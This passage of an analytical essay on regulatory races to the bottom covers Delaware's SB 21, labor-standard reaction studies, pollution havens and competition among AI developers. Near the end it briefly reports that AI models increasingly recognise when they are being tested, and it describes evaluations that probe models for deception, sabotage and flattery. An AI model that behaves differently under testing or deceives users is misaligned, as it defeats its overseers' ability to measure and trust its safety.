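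Nevada's success would lead to a race only if Delaware loosened its own law in response, and Delaware has sometimes tightened it instead. In 2015 it banned company rules that made shareholders pay the legal costs of certain lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* describes a study which found that companies nationwide then stopped adopting such rules, even in states that hadn't banned them. If Delaware's decisions influence companies everywhere, companies gain less by leaving, and the threat to leave puts less pressure on Delaware.

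### Delaware loosens its law

That threat became much more serious in 2024. In January the Court of Chancery canceled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla then moved its incorporation to Texas. By early 2025 other controlling shareholders were announcing plans to move their companies out of Delaware. The state responded with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed on March 25, 2025.

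SB 21 mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, such as selling a business they own to the listed company they control. Previously, such a deal needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid close review by the courts. Under SB 21 either approval is enough, except when the controlling shareholder is buying out all the others, which still requires both. Nobody with less than a third of the votes now counts as a controlling shareholder for this purpose. The law also makes it harder to challenge directors' independence and to inspect company records.

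Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared how share prices reacted when SB 21 became public at the 1,000 largest Delaware companies and the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware companies lost an average of 1.4% relative to the others, which Khoo and Tallarita convert to roughly $700 billion. That figure is accurate only if the very largest companies, which account for most of the total value, lost about as much as the average company.

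The losses were larger where SB 21 mattered most. Companies in which a shareholder had more than 15% of the votes lost about 1.5 percentage points more than other Delaware companies. Those with a special class of shares that gives insiders extra votes lost about 2.3 points more than those without one. This pattern makes it less likely that unrelated news caused the fall, but doesn't rule it out. Delaware companies tend to be larger and to have gone public more recently, so a bad week for such companies could look like a reaction to the law. Khoo and Tallarita controlled for size, profitability and debt. A later version of their study reports similar results with several ways of adjusting for risk, and that actively managed funds reduced their holdings of Delaware companies relative to index funds.

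Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, found no effect. In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), they compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the rest of the index from the bill's introduction to its signing. They call their analysis simple, and it does not control for differences such as size or industry. If daily price movements are independent, random variation over the 27 trading days they studied is about five times as large as over one day, which could easily hide a loss of 1.4%. Their result is therefore weak evidence that SB 21 was harmless, but it is a reason to doubt that the largest companies lost as much as the $700 billion figure implies.

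Pacces notes that some of the losses were reversed after amendments clarified that courts would still play a role. Investors may therefore have feared uncertainty as much as the new rules. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) still predict, based on theory rather than measurement, that looser rules on controlling shareholders will cause large losses for public investors.

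If investors expected other states to loosen their laws in response to SB 21, companies outside Delaware would have lost value too. Comparing them with Delaware companies would then understate the harm.

### Competition or correction?

Critics called SB 21 a "billionaire's bill", while supporters called it a "course correction" because they thought judges had become too suspicious of controlling shareholders. Pacces observes that both sides accept that the threat of companies leaving prompted the law, but they disagree about whether it was a good law. Share prices are relevant to that disagreement, but they can't show why lawmakers acted, because a law can benefit or harm shareholders whether or not competitive pressure led to it.

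The timing suggests that competition mattered. Foley, a law firm, describes departures by listed companies as rare from 2020 to 2023. Supporters of SB 21 say that judges had been going too far for about a decade, yet the legislature acted only when companies threatened to leave. It then bypassed the usual drafting process and finished in 36 days, according to Foley's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law*. But the legal problem had also grown in 2024, when Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Match* that the requirement for two approvals applied to all conflicted deals with controlling shareholders. The court's decision and the threats to leave came too close together to separate their effects by timing alone.

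Lawmakers also said they were worried about losing companies. Krista Griffith, a sponsor of the bill, called each departure "a financial loss that impacts every Delawarean", according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware's Corporate Law*. This is better evidence than a warning from a company that wants looser rules, because Griffith had a vote. Still, politicians who wanted the change for other reasons might have chosen the argument most likely to persuade their colleagues.

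A draft of the same reform from before companies threatened to leave would be good evidence that the reform was meant to correct a legal problem. So would a similar reform in a state that had the same problem but little tax revenue at stake, though no state resembles Delaware closely enough to make that comparison easy. Evidence that legislators had opposed the change until companies started leaving would point to competition.

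Events since SB 21 don't settle the matter either. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counts 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas in the first half of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025, though lawyers quoted there see no mass exodus. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman, in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), report that Delaware's share of companies going public fell from a historical average of about 87% to 61.8% in 2025. Pacces, however, cites a substantial rise in new Delaware incorporations that year. Both can be true, because most new companies are far from going public. Continued departures don't show that SB 21 failed, since more companies might have left without it.

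Arbitration may provide a clearer test. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates stock markets, no longer opposes companies requiring shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitrators instead of courts. In Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026), Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock predict that some states will change their laws to allow these requirements because companies want them. They argue that Delaware will then have to respond "even if it would prefer not to". If Delaware gives way only after companies start leaving for those states, it will be hard to argue that its lawmakers wanted the change anyway.

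The SEC is also preparing to let states decide when shareholders can put proposals to a company's annual vote. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a race to the bottom. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the group that drafts most changes to Delaware's corporate law took up the subject in November 2026. But the federal decision would affect every state at once, so new restrictions in several states wouldn't by themselves show a race. The evidence would be stronger if the states losing companies, or those with the most tax revenue at stake, restricted proposals most after their rivals had done so.

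## Tests of whether governments follow each other's labor standards

Labor rights researchers have often tested the third link of a race, which most studies of trade, factories and share prices leave out. They estimate how one government's standards change when its competitors' standards change, a relationship economists call a reaction function.

### The spatial-lag equation

Davies and Vadlamannati estimated a reaction function for labor rights with an equation of this kind:

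*labor score = r × competitors' average score + p × last year's score + b × other characteristics + country effect + trend + error*

The labor score comes from an index by the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno. It covers 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike, and a higher score means better protection. The equation includes the previous year's score because labor conditions change slowly. The other characteristics include income, democracy and whether the governing party is on the left. The country effect is a fixed effect, and the trend allows for a steady worldwide rise or fall.

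The average score of a country's competitors is called the spatial lag. The name comes from geography, but competitors don't have to be neighbors. The number *r* measures how strongly a country responds to that average. If *r* is 0.4 and the average falls by 1 point, the country lowers its own score by 0.4 points in the same year.

Davies and Vadlamannati mainly weighted the average by the size of each competitor's economy, reasoning that investors like large markets, so a cut in standards there diverts more investment. If a country's three competitors have economies of $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the largest competitor's score falls by 5 points, the average falls by 3, and a country with an *r* of 0.4 lowers its own score by 1.2. The country would lower its score by only 0.2 if the smallest competitor made the same cut.

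Researchers have to choose the weights before they estimate anything, and in doing so they assume which countries compete with each other. If that assumption is wrong, *r* measures a government's reactions to countries it may not be watching.

### Why a simple regression exaggerates the reaction

Suppose there are only two countries, A and B, and each reacts to the other with strength *r*. Each also has its own shocks, such as a change of government, which are independent and equal in size:

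*A = r × B + a*
*B = r × A + b*

When *b* changes, B moves and A follows. When *a* changes, A moves and B follows. A researcher who regresses A's score on B's can't separate these cases, and so counts B's reactions to A as if they were A's reactions to B. Solving the two equations gives:

*A = (a + r × b) / (1 − r²)*
*B = (b + r × a) / (1 − r²)*

The regression divides the covariance of A and B, which is proportional to 2*r*, by the variance of B, which is proportional to 1 + *r*². The result is 2*r* / (1 + *r*²). If the true reaction is 0.20, the regression returns 0.40 / 1.04, or 0.385, almost twice the right answer. (AI developers that react to each other's safety policies would create the same problem.)

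Common shocks, such as a recession that hits both A and B, make the problem worse. The last column of the table shows the results if the shocks to A and B have a correlation of 0.3.

| True reaction | Regression result with unrelated shocks | Regression result with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.385 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Economists use the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling which government is following which. *Minimum Wage Competition between Local Governments in China* (Li, Kanbur and Lin, 2018) describes it as the main obstacle to measuring how cities react to each other.

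Researchers usually address this problem by using competitors' characteristics as instrumental variables. Suppose B becomes more democratic, which directly raises its labor score by 4.8 points. A raises its own score by a fifth of B's increase, B responds slightly to A, and the scores settle with B up 5 points and A up 1. Dividing A's change by B's gives 0.20, A's true reaction to B. The instrument fails if a wave of democratization spreads across a region and the researcher's measure of democracy misses part of it, because A's unions may then gain rights without A's government reacting to B.

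*Tax competition among local governments* (Lyytikäinen 2011) used a Finnish reform to test whether municipalities respond to their neighbors' tax rates. In 2000 the government raised the minimum general property tax rate from 0.2% to 0.5%. About 40% of municipalities had been below the new minimum, so their rates rose for a reason unrelated to their neighbors. For each percentage point that neighbors' rates rose, a municipality changed its own rate by an estimated 0.045 points in the full sample, and by −0.089 points among municipalities already above the new minimum. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas the median estimate in earlier studies of local taxes, mostly from other countries, was 0.4.

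Finland may simply have had little tax competition, since its system of grants takes away much of what a municipality gains by attracting business. But Lyytikäinen also applied the usual spatial methods to the Finnish data, and the comparison suggested that these methods tend to overestimate reactions. The reform is a limited test of races to the bottom because it only forced taxes up and can't show whether municipalities would have followed a neighbor's cut.

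### Evidence that countries follow each other down

Davies and Vadlamannati estimated an *r* of 0.41 for 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. A fall of one standard deviation (about 2.4 points) in competitors' average score lowered a country's own score by about 1 point, or 3.8% of the average score. The effect was 6.1% when they weighted competitors by income per person and 2.5% when they weighted them by openness to trade. Because labor scores were also falling over the period, they interpreted the result as a race to the bottom.

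Taken literally, the main estimates imply that a fall in every country's score would accelerate. In the model, about 75% of a change in a country's score carries over into the next year, and the country's reaction to other countries adds to that. If every country's score fell by 1 point, the fall would grow to about 1.27 points a year later and keep growing. The estimates are imprecise, and the true values could be low enough for the fall to fade, but the estimate of the carryover, the reaction or both is probably too high.

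The results for labor practices don't have this problem. Davies and Vadlamannati ran the analysis separately for laws and for practices. When they weighted competitors by the size of their economies, *r* was 0.37 for practices and a statistically insignificant 0.13 for laws. The figure for laws became significant with the other two sets of weights, but a typical fall in other countries still had a smaller effect on laws than on practices.

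One explanation is that governments keep good labor laws but compete by not enforcing them. Wang argues in *Replication Data for: Thinking outside the Box* that states rarely weaken their labor laws, even under pressure from competitors, because doing so is politically damaging. Davies and Vadlamannati also found that countries that had ratified two international conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices than otherwise similar countries. However, competitors' average score for laws varied only half as much as their average score for practices, which makes any reaction to competitors' laws harder to detect. The difference between 0.37 and 0.13 may therefore partly reflect how rarely laws change.

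The reaction was strongest among countries with weak labor rights. When Davies and Vadlamannati split the sample in half, countries with below-average protection reacted to each other but not to those with better protection. Countries with better protection reacted to the weaker group but not clearly to each other. This is close to the lopsided pattern that a race to the bottom should produce. But the statistical check on the instruments returned a perfect score of 1.000 in all these estimates, which usually means that there are too many instruments for the check to be informative. Too many instruments can also bring back the bias they are supposed to remove.

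The most serious difficulty is separating governments' reactions to each other from events that affect every country. Researchers would normally include a fixed effect for each year, so that countries are compared only within the same year, but when Davies and Vadlamannati did this, *r* changed from 0.41 to −5.8. They had good reason to reject that figure. Each country's score is compared with an average that leaves it out, so within any year, countries with high scores face slightly lower averages. Suppose ten countries of equal size have scores that add up to 100. The other nine average 9.4 for a country that scores 15, and 10.6 for one that scores 5. Comparing these countries within a single year would always give an *r* of −9, whether or not any government reacts to another.

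Davies and Vadlamannati used a straight-line trend instead. That removes the effect of a steady worldwide decline, but not of a debt crisis or the collapse of communist governments, which affected many countries over a few years. Weighting competitors by the size of their economies makes this problem worse, because nearly every country's average then depends on the same few large economies. The averages rise and fall together, so the number of separate observations of competitors' standards is closer to 18 than to the 2,334 in the data.

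In their defense, Davies and Vadlamannati point out that laws and practices declined in similar ways, as did scores in the weaker and stronger groups of countries, so a shared trend alone should have produced similar reactions in every case. This is a reasonable argument against a steady trend as the explanation, but a weaker one against sudden shocks. An economic crisis can lead employers and police to crack down on unions without any change in the law, and it may do so mostly in countries where unions are already weak.

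The published article, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), uses a different sample from the working paper, covering 135 countries over 17 years. It reports competition among both developed and developing countries, and again finds it strongest among developing countries with weak standards. Li and colleagues report that the article's estimates of *r* are about 0.55 to 0.88, so the working paper's 3.8% effect shouldn't be attributed to it.

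### A stricter test finds no race

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) argue in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* that earlier researchers were too quick to interpret such results as a race. They studied competition for export markets, and their test differed in five ways from much of the earlier work.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used only years in which the labor practices of a country's competitors had, on balance, worsened, to avoid mistaking governments copying each other's improvements for a race to the bottom.

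Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also measured how closely countries compete. Earlier work on exports had compared countries using ten broad categories of goods, one of which included both cork products and steel. They used a finer classification and gave more weight to countries with a similar mix of exports. They then adjusted for each competitor's size, using its share of world exports in the goods that both countries sell. This adjustment reflects the fact that China's labor practices matter more to Cambodia's clothing factories than Cambodia's do to China's.

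Their fourth choice was to let exposure to competition differ between countries. In a weighted average like the one Davies and Vadlamannati used, each country's weights add up to 1, so all countries count as equally exposed. Suppose one country has two competitors, with similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.6, while another has a single competitor with a score of 0.1. If all the competitors' labor scores fall by 5 points, the average falls by 5 for both countries, even though the second has hardly any competition. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divided all the similarity scores by the same number. If that number is 1.5, the measure falls by 5 points for the first country and by only 0.33 for the second.

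Finally, they dealt with endogeneity by using competitors' level of democracy and government ideology as instruments. These predicted competitors' labor practices well, with F-statistics of 198 and 44 in the two main datasets, far above 10, the level below which instruments are usually considered weak.

The first dataset, the practices part of Mosley's index, covers 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and gave an estimated reaction of 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. The second covers 144 countries from 1994 to 2010 and gave −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the second is negative, whereas a race to the bottom would make it positive.

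The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.045 to 0.053 in the first dataset and from −0.143 to 0.093 in the second. The two studies measure competitors' standards in different units, so it is misleading to compare these ranges with 0.41, even though they exclude it. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's measure is a weighted sum, and the weights can add up to a different total for each country. If they add up to 0.5, a 1-point fall in every competitor's score lowers the sum by half a point, and a coefficient of 0.053 implies a response of less than 0.03 points. If they add up to 5, the same coefficient implies a substantial response of 0.27 points.

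Reactions in the second dataset could also grow larger over time than its interval suggests. In that model, about 73% of a change in a country's score carries over to the next year, so if competitors' standards fell permanently, a first-year reaction of 0.093 could build up to about 0.34. The dataset also has only five levels of protection, from 0 to 4, so a modest increase in violations may not change a country's score. The first dataset is better evidence against a race because it is more precise and only 15% of a change carries over.

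The result held under many changes to the method. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no race when they included years in which competitors improved, ignored the size of competitors, replaced their controls for time with a trend, or looked only at poorer countries or only at non-democracies. A simpler regression without instruments also showed no race. This is somewhat reassuring because simpler methods usually exaggerate reactions, but less so here because the study compared each country with its competitors' practices in the previous year, which already reduces the reflection problem. The only hint of a race, in the second dataset with the ten broad export categories, was only weakly significant.

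They also looked for regulatory chill, in which fear of losing business stops a government from improving labor rights. A government held back by this fear should be more willing to improve them once its competitors have done so. They found no sign of this. However, the test can detect chill only where competitors improve enough to remove the fear. If every country in a group holds back, there is no improvement for the others to follow, and the test would miss the chill.

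### Different kinds of competition, or different methods?

Both sets of results could be correct if governments weaken labor rights to attract investors but not to help exporters. Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for foreign investment, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi note that their own finding may not apply to that kind of competition.

An earlier study, *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?* (Mosley and Uno, 2007), found almost the reverse. In 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, labor rights were better where foreign investment was higher and worse where trade competition was stronger. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2023) found little evidence that globalization moves labor rights in either direction. But most of the instruments in that study were weak, as McLaren (2026) acknowledges in a description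 of the data, which cover 185 countries. The only strong effect with strong instruments was that more trade between related companies, such as branches of a multinational, improved labor rights in developing countries. Both studies test whether exposure to globalization changes labor rights, not whether governments react to each other, but they give little support to the idea that investment causes a race to the bottom and exports don't.

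Davies and Vadlamannati's weights don't isolate competition for investment either. Large economies attract investors, but they are also large exporters, and other governments may imitate them for reasons unrelated to business.

The two studies rely on the same index of labor practices for 1985 to 2002, so their disagreement must come largely from how they used it. None of the changes that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tried one at a time produced clear evidence of a race. The biggest remaining difference is which countries count as competitors. Davies and Vadlamannati probably found a larger reaction because a few large economies dominate their average, which makes it likely to pick up worldwide events along with any real competition. Their study is therefore weak evidence of a race for investment. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi provide fairly good evidence that export competition didn't cause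 a large, general race.

Governments could be competing on labor standards even if their average reaction to each other is zero, because some may lower their standards when a competitor does while others raise theirs. Guasti (2020), in *The systemic effects of labour rights promotion*, found that when a country signed a trade agreement with the United States that included labor provisions, labor abuses could increase among its competitors. The competitors seem to have moved away from the stricter standard. Other countries may respond to a rival's cut by improving their own standards and selling to more demanding customers. *Does Compliance Pay?* found evidence of such customers in a study of more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries. Factories that came to meet retailers' social standards saw orders rise by an average of 4%, mostly in the clothing industry.

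All of these country comparisons also use a narrow definition of labor standards. The indexes mostly measure union rights, and Janz and Messerschmidt quote other researchers' warning that it is "largely inappropriate" to treat these as a measure of working conditions in general. A government could leave unions alone while cutting factory safety inspections, and neither study would detect it.

### Minimum wages in Chinese cities

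Minimum wages are easier to measure than union rights, and cities in one country have more in common than countries do. Li and colleagues collected the minimum wages of 252 Chinese cities from 2004 to 2012. They found that when other cities changed their minimum wage by 1 yuan, a city changed its own by 0.7 to 3.2 yuan in the same direction, depending on the method and how the researchers weighted other cities.

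After adjusting for inflation, the average minimum wage doubled from 366 yuan in 2004 to 745 in 2012, so the results mostly show cities following each other's increases. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as a possible race to the bottom. They suggest that, besides trying to attract capital, cities may have competed for increasingly scarce workers, and local leaders may have wanted to impress the superiors who compare cities when deciding on promotions. Competition for capital could still have held down the increases, but the estimates can't show whether it did.

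A reaction above 1 is also hard to believe. If each city raised its minimum wage by 3.2 yuan for every 1-yuan increase elsewhere, cities would keep reacting to each other and wages would rise without limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge Lyytikäinen's finding that the usual methods exaggerate reactions, but reply that their city fixed effects should remove most of the bias. Those fixed effects only remove lasting differences between cities. In many provinces, the provincial government sorts cities into about four groups and sets a minimum for each, so neighboring cities may raise wages together because of a single provincial decision. Year controls don't remove these shared increases, because they only account for nationwide changes. Leaving out one province at a time made little difference to the results, but the remaining provinces still set minimums for their own cities. A better test would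 compare neighboring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border.

Cities have more control over enforcement. Li and colleagues used household surveys from 66 cities between 2004 and 2009 to calculate the share of workers who earned less than the legal minimum. When that share rose by 1 percentage point in other cities, it rose by 0.38 to 0.85 points in a given city. Only the lowest of the three estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. The result is consistent with governments competing by neglecting enforcement, but a regional slump that pushed down wages in several cities could produce the same pattern.

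Trade can also raise labor standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found a California effect, in which exporting countries' labor rights move towards the standards of the countries that buy their goods. By their account, who a country trades with matters more for its labor rights than how much it trades. This is another reason not to treat all interdependence as competition, although Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no race to the bottom after controlling for the labor practices of each country's customers.

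### American states

Researchers used spatial lags to study environmental policy in American states before they used them to study labor rights. Davies and Vadlamannati summarize the early studies, including work by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, as generally consistent with a race to the bottom. States are easier to compare than countries because they enforce many of the same federal laws. But a change in federal policy is a common shock that affects all states at once, and federal minimum standards limit how far states can lower their own standards in response to each other.

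Showing that governments move their standards in the same direction as their competitors isn't enough to show a race to the bottom here either, because they could be raising standards together. David Konisky's two studies tested whether states respond mainly to competitors with laxer environmental regulation, and they reached different conclusions. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi address a similar problem for labor rights by restricting their analysis to years of decline.

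## Why the measured races were weaker than expected

Most of these studies found weaker reactions than people who fear a race to the bottom had predicted. Either the pressure on governments and companies was weak, or the tests failed to detect it. The results are reassuring about AI only if the tests could have detected a race and whatever kept the pressure weak also holds for AI.

### Small costs or heavy factories?

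The usual explanation for the weak effects on trade is that pollution rules cost most companies very little. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) tested this explanation and two others on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. Pollution control cost these industries about 1% of what they spent on materials. Across all industries and trading partners, a 20% rise in that cost was associated with a rise of less than 1% in net imports, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

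If low costs were the reason, the few industries with high costs should have reacted more strongly to further increases. They seemed to react less, although the difference was only weakly significant. Ederington and colleagues suspected that the dirtiest industries were also the hardest to move. To measure how tied each industry was to its location, they looked at its shipping costs, its investment in buildings, and how closely its plants clustered together. Cement makers, for example, can't move far from their customers because cement is expensive to transport.

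| Type of industry | Change in net imports, as a share of shipments, when pollution control costs rise by 1 percentage point | Change in net imports when those costs rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to move | +0.2 points | +0.4% |
| Typical | +0.96 points | +2% |
| Easy to move | +1.5 points | +3.2% |

The paper's text describes the changes in the middle column as decreases, but its coefficients imply increases. Investment in buildings accounted for most of the difference. Once the analysis allowed for mobility, high-cost industries no longer seemed less sensitive than others. But that estimate is very imprecise, and published abatement costs can fall when the dirtiest producers leave, which could hide the reaction the test was meant to detect, so low costs may still be part of the explanation.

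The other explanation was that rich countries trade mostly with each other and have similarly strict rules. For American trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a 10% rise in costs went with a rise of about 2% in net imports, while trade with OECD members showed no clear effect. The contrast was weaker when Ederington and colleagues sorted countries by the strictness of their environmental rules, because the effect for the lax countries was too small to be statistically significant.

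### What else held standards up

Countries with strict environmental rules often have the machinery and skilled labor that polluting industries need. In the same study, American industries did better in trade with non-OECD countries the more machinery and skilled labor they used. A steel company that moves to a poorer country to cut pollution-control costs may lose more from worse equipment and a shortage of engineers than it saves.

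People also demand more protection as they get richer, as they do in Im and McLaren's model. According to the World Bank, labor and environmental standards generally improve as countries develop, and low standards do not usually give them a significant competitive advantage. Frankel's *The Environment and Globalization* (2003) surveyed the statistical evidence and found little sign that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average. For sulfur dioxide and similar pollutants, the benefits of trade seemed to outweigh the effects of any race to the bottom.

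But rising incomes can hide competitive pressure without removing it. Suppose growing prosperity would have raised a country's standard from 5 to 8, but fear of losing business held it to 6. A researcher looking for a race would see an improvement and find no race, even though competition had kept the standard two points lower. Strict rules in large markets can hide pressure in the same way. If California's rules push carmakers toward higher standards while competition for factories leads governments to lower theirs, the average reaction may be close to zero.

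### What the tests missed

Several tests also had faults that could hide a race. States adjusted their rules to the investment they were getting, which made it hard to separate cause from effect. Researchers had to guess which countries competed with each other. Studies of yearly changes couldn't detect a race that had ended before the records began.

Correcting these faults usually increased the estimated effect of rules on business, but it often reduced the estimated effect of governments on each other. *Pollution Havens* lists four studies of American trade, published between 2003 and 2012, which all found that stricter rules raised net imports, although Ederington and colleagues found a clear effect only for some industries and trading partners. More careful tests of whether governments follow each other found smaller reactions in Finnish property taxes and in labor rights among exporters,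 for example. So the early studies probably underestimated how much business responds to rules, but there is much less reason to think they underestimated how much governments respond to each other.

Regulatory chill is the main reason to doubt that the race among governments was as weak as measured. *Stuck In the Mud* (1997) argued that competition for world markets would slow the improvement of environmental policy rather than reverse it. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no chill in labor rights, but this is only mildly reassuring because their test would miss it wherever a whole group of countries held back.

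Regulatory chill is especially plausible in AI because governments have far fewer safety rules to weaken than they had in pollution and labor law, which had built up over decades. The main effect of competition may therefore be to deter them from passing new rules.

### The price of waiting

The Census Bureau surveyed what manufacturers spent on pollution control, but no public survey records what AI developers spend on safety. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.). Testing could therefore be a small part of the total, as pollution control was of most manufacturers' costs.

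The larger cost is probably delay. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, so a company that holds back a finished model loses some of the time it would have spent ahead. As an invented example, suppose a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month for the six months until a rival overtook it, and safety testing costs $10 million and takes two months. If the rival doesn't wait, the company loses $200 million in sales, twenty times the cost of the tests. If the rival also has to wait two months, the company still gets its six months in the lead, starting two months later.

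A survey of safety budgets would therefore miss most of the cost of caution. The example also shows that this cost depends on whether competitors test. A chimney filter costs a factory the same whether or not the factory next door has one, but two months of testing cost a company far less when all its competitors test too. The example overstates the cost for companies that can test a model while developing it, and for those that gain little by being first.

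### Who can move, and what they can see

AI developers are partly immobile on the measures that Ederington and colleagues used, because they depend on expensive data centers and cluster where researchers live. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A country with that much of the industry could probably tighten its rules without losing many developers, for the same reason that rich countries kept their steel mills.

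AI products are extremely mobile because companies can sell them over the internet almost anywhere. A developer that dislikes a country's rules can delay its launch there without closing an office. The country then loses access to a product instead of losing a factory, and its businesses may press the government to relax the rules.

AI developers can compete without relocating, because customers can switch between them. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months of its launch (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Most of them were trying a chatbot for the first time, so the figure doesn't show how easily people switch between rivals, but factories have never moved nearly that fast. The difficulty of moving factories protected pollution rules, but it gives us little reason to expect AI developers to keep their standards high.

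Customers could protect standards if they preferred safer products and could recognize them. Bengio and colleagues explain that recognizing them is hard because outsiders mostly don't know what safety problems came up during development. Published test scores can also mislead. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. A customer who compared the scores and then tried both might well choose the friendlier, less accurate model.

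Rising incomes are unlikely to help much either, because they changed what voters wanted from pollution and labor law over decades, while AI changes within months. A visible disaster could raise the demand for protection much faster, but only after some harm was done.

### Can Europe pull AI standards up?

The California effect works when a company would rather make one version of a product than two. This describes leading AI developers well, because training a model costs too much to repeat for each market. If the European Union requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, people outside Europe benefit from the same tests.

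Low running costs should strengthen the effect. According to Bengio's 2025 report, GPT-4, one of OpenAI's earlier models, cost an estimated $40 million to train but costs a few cents per query to run. Once a model is trained, most of the revenue from additional European customers is profit, so a developer has a good reason to accept European rules rather than leave. This reason is weaker if the developer is short of computing power and could sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere.

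Safeguards that a developer adds after training are easier to vary by country. A company can block certain requests in Paris and allow them in Texas if it can tell where its users are. European rules on how people may use AI are therefore less likely to spread to other countries than rules on testing.

Even rules on testing may not spread well, because they govern how a product is made, and the California effect is weaker for such rules. Nobody can tell from using a chatbot how carefully its developer tested it, so European regulators have to rely partly on documents such as safety frameworks. Companies may then use the same documents worldwide without becoming much more cautious. Bengio and colleagues also point out that leading developers use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Rules about what companies sell in Europe have less influence on these internal models.

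Standards show signs of having spread, but it is hard to tell whether Europe was responsible. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the year the EU's code of practice appeared. But many leading developers had already promised to publish such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and California passed its own law in 2025, so comparing dates can't separate these influences.

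### Does competition make AI safer?

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition is already improving safety, because the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to get better at alignment, or making models behave as people intend. The main evidence comes from Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior. A separate model then scores the results. Measured misbehavior fell considerably during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress.

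Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, each problem a company finds and fixes makes the next one easier to fix, and slowing down means learning less.

This argument has some merit. Customers complain when a model lies to them or ruins their work, and once one company solves the problem, its rivals have to solve it too. Bengio's 2025 report also says that the damage to a company's reputation from releasing risky models could outweigh the short-term benefits of cutting corners.

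But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. Researchers might have made the same progress in a less competitive market, and Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether" although it competes in the same market. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. And once developers train models to score better, the scores can rise faster than the safety they are supposed to measure. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

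A more basic problem is that customers mainly reward reliability, which they notice every day, and have much less reason to reward protection against a disaster that will probably never happen or would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and its developer would pay for 5% of it. A safeguard that removed the danger would save society $10 million a year on average but save the developer only $500,000. If the safeguard cost $2 million a year, the developer would lose money on it even though it would be worthwhile for society. Wildavsky's trial and error doesn't work well for this kind of danger, since the first error could be the disaster.

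Companies do sometimes take such precautions anyway. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Presumably few customers had asked for these safeguards. The companies may have acted partly from fear of lawsuits or regulation, or because of their employees' own convictions. These releases are evidence that companies sometimes stay cautious despite competition, but not that competition makes them cautious.

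Even when companies copy a rival's good practice, they can be slow to do it. Anthropic describes its strategy as starting a "race to the top", in which safety becomes a selling point that rivals have to match. Meta published its first safety framework about 17 months after Anthropic did. When several developers are near the frontier, the least careful one may matter more than the average.

### A study cited for a race it did not find

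Bengio chaired the 96 experts who produced the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which governments around the world had backed. The report describes markets where products are expensive to develop, cheap to distribute, and more useful the more people use them. It says that economic theory and empirical studies have shown that when such markets are highly competitive, firms "tend to under-invest in safety measures".

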